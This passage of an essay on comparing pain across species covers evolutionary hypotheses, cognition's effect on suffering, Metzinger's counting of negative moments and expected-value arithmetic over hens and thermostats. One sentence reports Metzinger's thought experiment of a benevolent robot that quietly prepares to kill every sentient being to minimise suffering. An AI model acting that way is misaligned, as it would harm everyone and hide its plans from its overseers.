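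The hypothesis has at least two weaknesses. First, evolution could have made people express more distress without making them feel more. Second, hardly anything is known about how pain changed as humans evolved, as the pain researcher Amanda Williams writes in *Symposia Abstracts*. Some early humans did survive serious injuries, which suggests that others helped them.

Strong pain can also evolve in animals that get no help from others. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, compare pain to a smoke detector, which is worth having even if it often goes off for burnt toast. Suppose resting a healthy leg lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and walking on a broken one lowers it by 200. The animal does best to rest whenever the chance of a break is above 1 in 200, so most of its rests will be unnecessary. This reasoning applies to a solitary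 lizard as much as to a person.

Finlay and Syal's hypothesis implies that more things hurt humans than hurt other animals, and perhaps that some things hurt humans more. Even if they are right, a broken leg might still hurt a hen as much as it hurts a person.

### What a simpler mind lacks

The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argued in 2011 that pain may sometimes be worse for animals because they understand less. Akhtar's reasons, according to Rethink Priorities, include people's ability to remember being free of pain, expect to be free of it again and decide to think about something else. An animal that can do none of these may be unable to "get outside of" its present state. A woman having a tooth drilled knows why it is happening and that it will be over soon, while a dog at the vet knows neither and may also be alarmed that its owner is holding it down.

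There is modest evidence for part of this. People who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments. This could be because they can turn their attention away from the pain. If so, animals with less control over their attention would feel pain more.

The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested another reason. If pain exists to teach animals what to avoid, slow learners might need stronger pain than clever ones. Rethink Priorities considers a similar argument and calls it entirely speculative, because learning might depend more on how regularly pain follows an action than on how much it hurts. An animal can easily learn to avoid a hot stone if every touch burns, even mildly. Very intense pain is also distracting, which would limit how far evolution could increase it. Short-lived animals have less time to use what they learn, so some biologists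 expect them to be less sensitive to pain.

Akhtar's argument also has a gap. An animal that cannot take comfort in foreseeing the end of its pain presumably cannot foresee the pain continuing either, so it is spared the despair of believing that the pain won't stop.

The animal welfare scientist James Yeates resolves much of this disagreement by distinguishing kinds of pain. Understanding reduces suffering when a pain is predictable, controllable and temporary, and increases it when the pain is none of these. This fits an experiment in which people expecting an electric shock they had felt before became less sensitive to pain, while people expecting one they had never felt became more sensitive. The multiplier for the same person would therefore be below 1 for a vaccination and above 1 for an incurable illness, just as the gain in the loop calculation could be negative or positive.

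### A peak in the middle

Akhtar also speculates that creatures with only a rudimentary sense of time and of themselves may be worst off, because they can dread a pain but can't put it in perspective. For example, a four-year-old who has had one injection may scream in the waiting room before the next. A baby doesn't know what is coming, and an adult knows that it takes two seconds. Rethink Priorities thinks that many birds and mammals could be in the four-year-old's position. If so, farm animals might suffer more than humans, although people often assume they suffer less.

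The example works because the injection is brief and useful. An adult diagnosed with terminal cancer understands far more than a child with the same diagnosis about what they will lose, and may spend months in fear. The peak could therefore be at moderate sophistication for some harms and at high sophistication for others. A child's scream also doesn't reliably show how bad the injection feels, since children gain more than adults do by showing distress.

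### How intense an animal's pain can be

These arguments all concern what the mind adds to pain or takes away from it. How intense an animal's feelings can be is a separate question. Rethink Priorities defines an animal's intensity range as the distance between the best and worst experiences it might have, and distinguishes this from the range that is common for its species. For example, pigs and chickens might both be able to reach −100 and +100, while pigs usually vary between −90 and +90 and chickens between −10 and +10. If moving an animal beyond its usual range were much more expensive than moving it within that range, a charity would generally do more good by helping the pigs.

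The review concludes that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity, because they have similar emotional brain systems and behavior. It reaches no firm conclusion about other animals. Researchers have no good way of comparing intensity across species, although some brain rhythms seem to track differences in pain in humans and other mammals.

Rethink Priorities thinks evolution rules out two extremes. An animal whose feelings were all extraordinarily faint would have little reason to act on them, and one whose feelings were all overwhelming could not make sensible decisions. The second argument is stronger. Faint feelings might still guide an insect well if their relative strengths were right, since it only needs to mind being eaten more than being hungry. Rethink Priorities replies that something would seem to be wrong with a person who went to great lengths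 to avoid very mild pains. But that person also has strong feelings to compare the mild ones with, which an insect with only faint feelings would lack.

Tomasik has explored the opposite possibility, that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. This would be true only if the intensity of pain depended on the proportion of an animal's pain neurons that are firing, and if small brains had a larger proportion firing at once. Rethink Priorities found little evidence for either assumption.

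The review finds that many of the abilities people call intelligence, such as self-awareness and foresight, plausibly affect the intensity of suffering, but it is often unclear whether they raise or lower it. These abilities are also largely independent of one another. A species might have excellent memory but poor control of its attention, so ranking animals from simple to clever would not rank them by how much they can suffer.

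### Counting bad moments

Metzinger proposes a way to count suffering without measuring its intensity. His unit is the negative self-model moment, a single conscious moment in which a creature has a bad state that it experiences as real and as its own. He thinks every episode of suffering consists of such moments, and that we should minimise how often they occur.

Researchers could estimate the number of negative moments by sampling, as Metzinger's group did with text messages, but this unit counts a moment of boredom as much as a moment of torture. Suppose each moment lasts half a second. An hour of agony then contains 7,200 negative moments, and 16 hours of mild boredom contain 115,200. By this count the boring day is 16 times as bad, so anyone offered the choice should take the hour of agony.

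The obvious fix is to weight each moment by its intensity. If agony scores 100 and boredom scores 1, the hour of agony comes to 720,000 and the boring day stays at 115,200. Metzinger's essay suggests urgency as the weight, since he says that suffering differs from happiness partly in its "urgency of change", and urgency comes in degrees. But we would then need a scale of urgency that applied to hens as well as people, a problem the unit seemed to avoid. We would also need to know whether a hen's moments last as long as a person's. If they were half as long, she would have twice as many in an hour.

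Counting only bad moments also makes an empty world the best possible one. Metzinger lists painlessly killing every sentient being among the logical ways to minimise suffering, and imagines a benevolent robot that reaches the same conclusion and quietly prepares to act on it. Someone who also gives good moments positive scores can use the same unit without preferring an empty world.

### One human and 100 hens

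A calculation with invented numbers shows how these uncertainties combine. One human and 100 hens each have an hour of equally intense pain, and each individual's pain is worth 1 unit before any adjustment. Only the human has a self-model. The human's total is 1 unit times a multiplier for self-modelling, which is 10 if reflection makes pain much worse, 1 if it makes no difference and 0.5 if it brings relief. The last column is based on a 50 per cent chance that pain counts only in creatures with a self-model.

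| Multiplier | Human | 100 hens, if their pain counts | 100 hens, with a 50% chance that it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |

The hens' pain outweighs the human's in every case. In general, it does so whenever

n × p > m

where n is the number of hens, p is the chance that their pain counts and m is the multiplier. At a multiplier of 10 and an even chance, 20 hens equal one human. For 100 hens to count for less than the human, the multiplier would have to be over 50 or the chance would have to fall. At a multiplier of 10 it would have to be under 10 per cent, and at a multiplier of 1 it would have to be under 1 per cent.

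So the result depends mainly on the number of hens and the assumption that their pains add up. With a single hen and an even chance that her pain counts, the result depends on the multiplier. The human's pain counts for more at 10 and at 1, and the two count equally at 0.5. Whether reflection makes pain two or three times worse therefore matters when one animal is involved but makes little difference to a policy affecting thousands.

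The assumption of equal pain matters just as much. If a hen's pain were a hundredth as intense as the human's, 100 hens would total 1 unit, or half a unit with the even chance. The human would then count for more at multipliers of 10 and 1. Rethink Priorities' review doesn't rule this out, nor does it rule out that hens feel pain more intensely than people do.

It isn't clear what "ten times as bad" means between species. For one person, economists can define it by choices under risk. If a man is indifferent between a guaranteed hour of toothache and a one in ten chance of an hour of kidney stone pain, the kidney stone pain is ten times as bad for him. But nobody can choose between an hour as a human and an hour as a hen with full knowledge of both. The usual solution is to assume that some reference experience, such as a broken leg, is equally bad for both, as the earlier example did for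 the hour of pain.

Averaging over different multipliers causes a further problem, because the result depends on whose pain is used as the unit. Suppose 10 and 0.5 are equally likely, and set aside the chance that hens' pain doesn't count. If we fix a hen's pain at 1 unit, the human's is worth 5.25 on average, and 100 hens equal about 19 humans. If we fix the human's pain at 1 unit instead, a hen's is worth either 0.1 or 2, which averages 1.05, and 100 hens equal 105 humans. The beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the answers differ more than fivefold. The hens' pain outweighs the human's either way, but with 10 hens the two methods would give about 2 humans and about 10, a difference that could easily change how a charity spent its money.

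### A billion thermostats

The same arithmetic applies to simple controllers. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a thermostat can be in pain, and that its pain, if real, is a thousandth as bad as the human's. Each thermostat calling for heat then has an expected weight of one billionth of a unit. A billion of them together have the same expected weight as one human in pain at a multiplier of 1.

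There are far more simple controllers than thermostats, especially if we count feedback circuits inside computer chips. A thousand trillion of them would count as much as a million humans in pain, but only as much as one human if the chance that they feel anything is one in a trillion rather than one in a million. Nobody can tell those chances apart on a question like this, so the total depends on a guess. People also disagree about whether the chance for hens is 10 per cent or 90 per cent, but that changes the total by a factor of nine at most.

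There is a good argument for adding up tiny weights anyway. If a fault in an aircraft exposes each of ten million passengers to a one in a million risk of death, the airline should fix it, because otherwise about ten people will die. But those risks are largely separate, so some deaths are almost certain. With identical thermostats, either all of them can be in pain or none can. However many there are, the chance that their total pain is zero is 99.9999 per cent. Someone who always goes by expected value will say this makes no difference. Others will reasonably want better odds before they leave a person in pain for the sake of thermostats.

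One response is to ignore any chance of feeling pain below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. This rule excludes thermostats but still counts hens. Any threshold is arbitrary, though, and the result depends on how we group the cases. If there are 1,000 kinds of device, each with a separate 1 in 20,000 chance of being able to feel pain, every kind falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of them feels pain is nearly 5 per cent.

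Another response appeals to how bad the pains are rather than how likely they are. Many people would say that no number of brief itches could be worse than one person's hour of torture, but they would save 100 people from broken legs before saving one. On this view, the hens' pains add up because each is as bad as the human's, while the thermostats' pains are too slight for any number of them to outweigh it. But one can get from torture to itches in small steps. At each step, the pain becomes slightly milder and a thousand times as many people have it, which seems worse overall. If every step does make things worse, then enough itches are worse than torture, so anyone who denies this must say where the series stops getting worse.

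Thermostats' states may also not be bad at all. Their welfare might be positive, as Tomasik pointed out about simple programs. If a thermostat that can feel anything is as likely to be content as to be in pain, the expected total is zero for a billion thermostats or a trillion. If the chance of pain is 51 per cent and the chance of an equally strong contentment is 49 per cent, the expected total for a billion is a fiftieth of a unit of pain. That is less than the expected total for a single hen, even if there is only a one in twenty chance that her pain counts.
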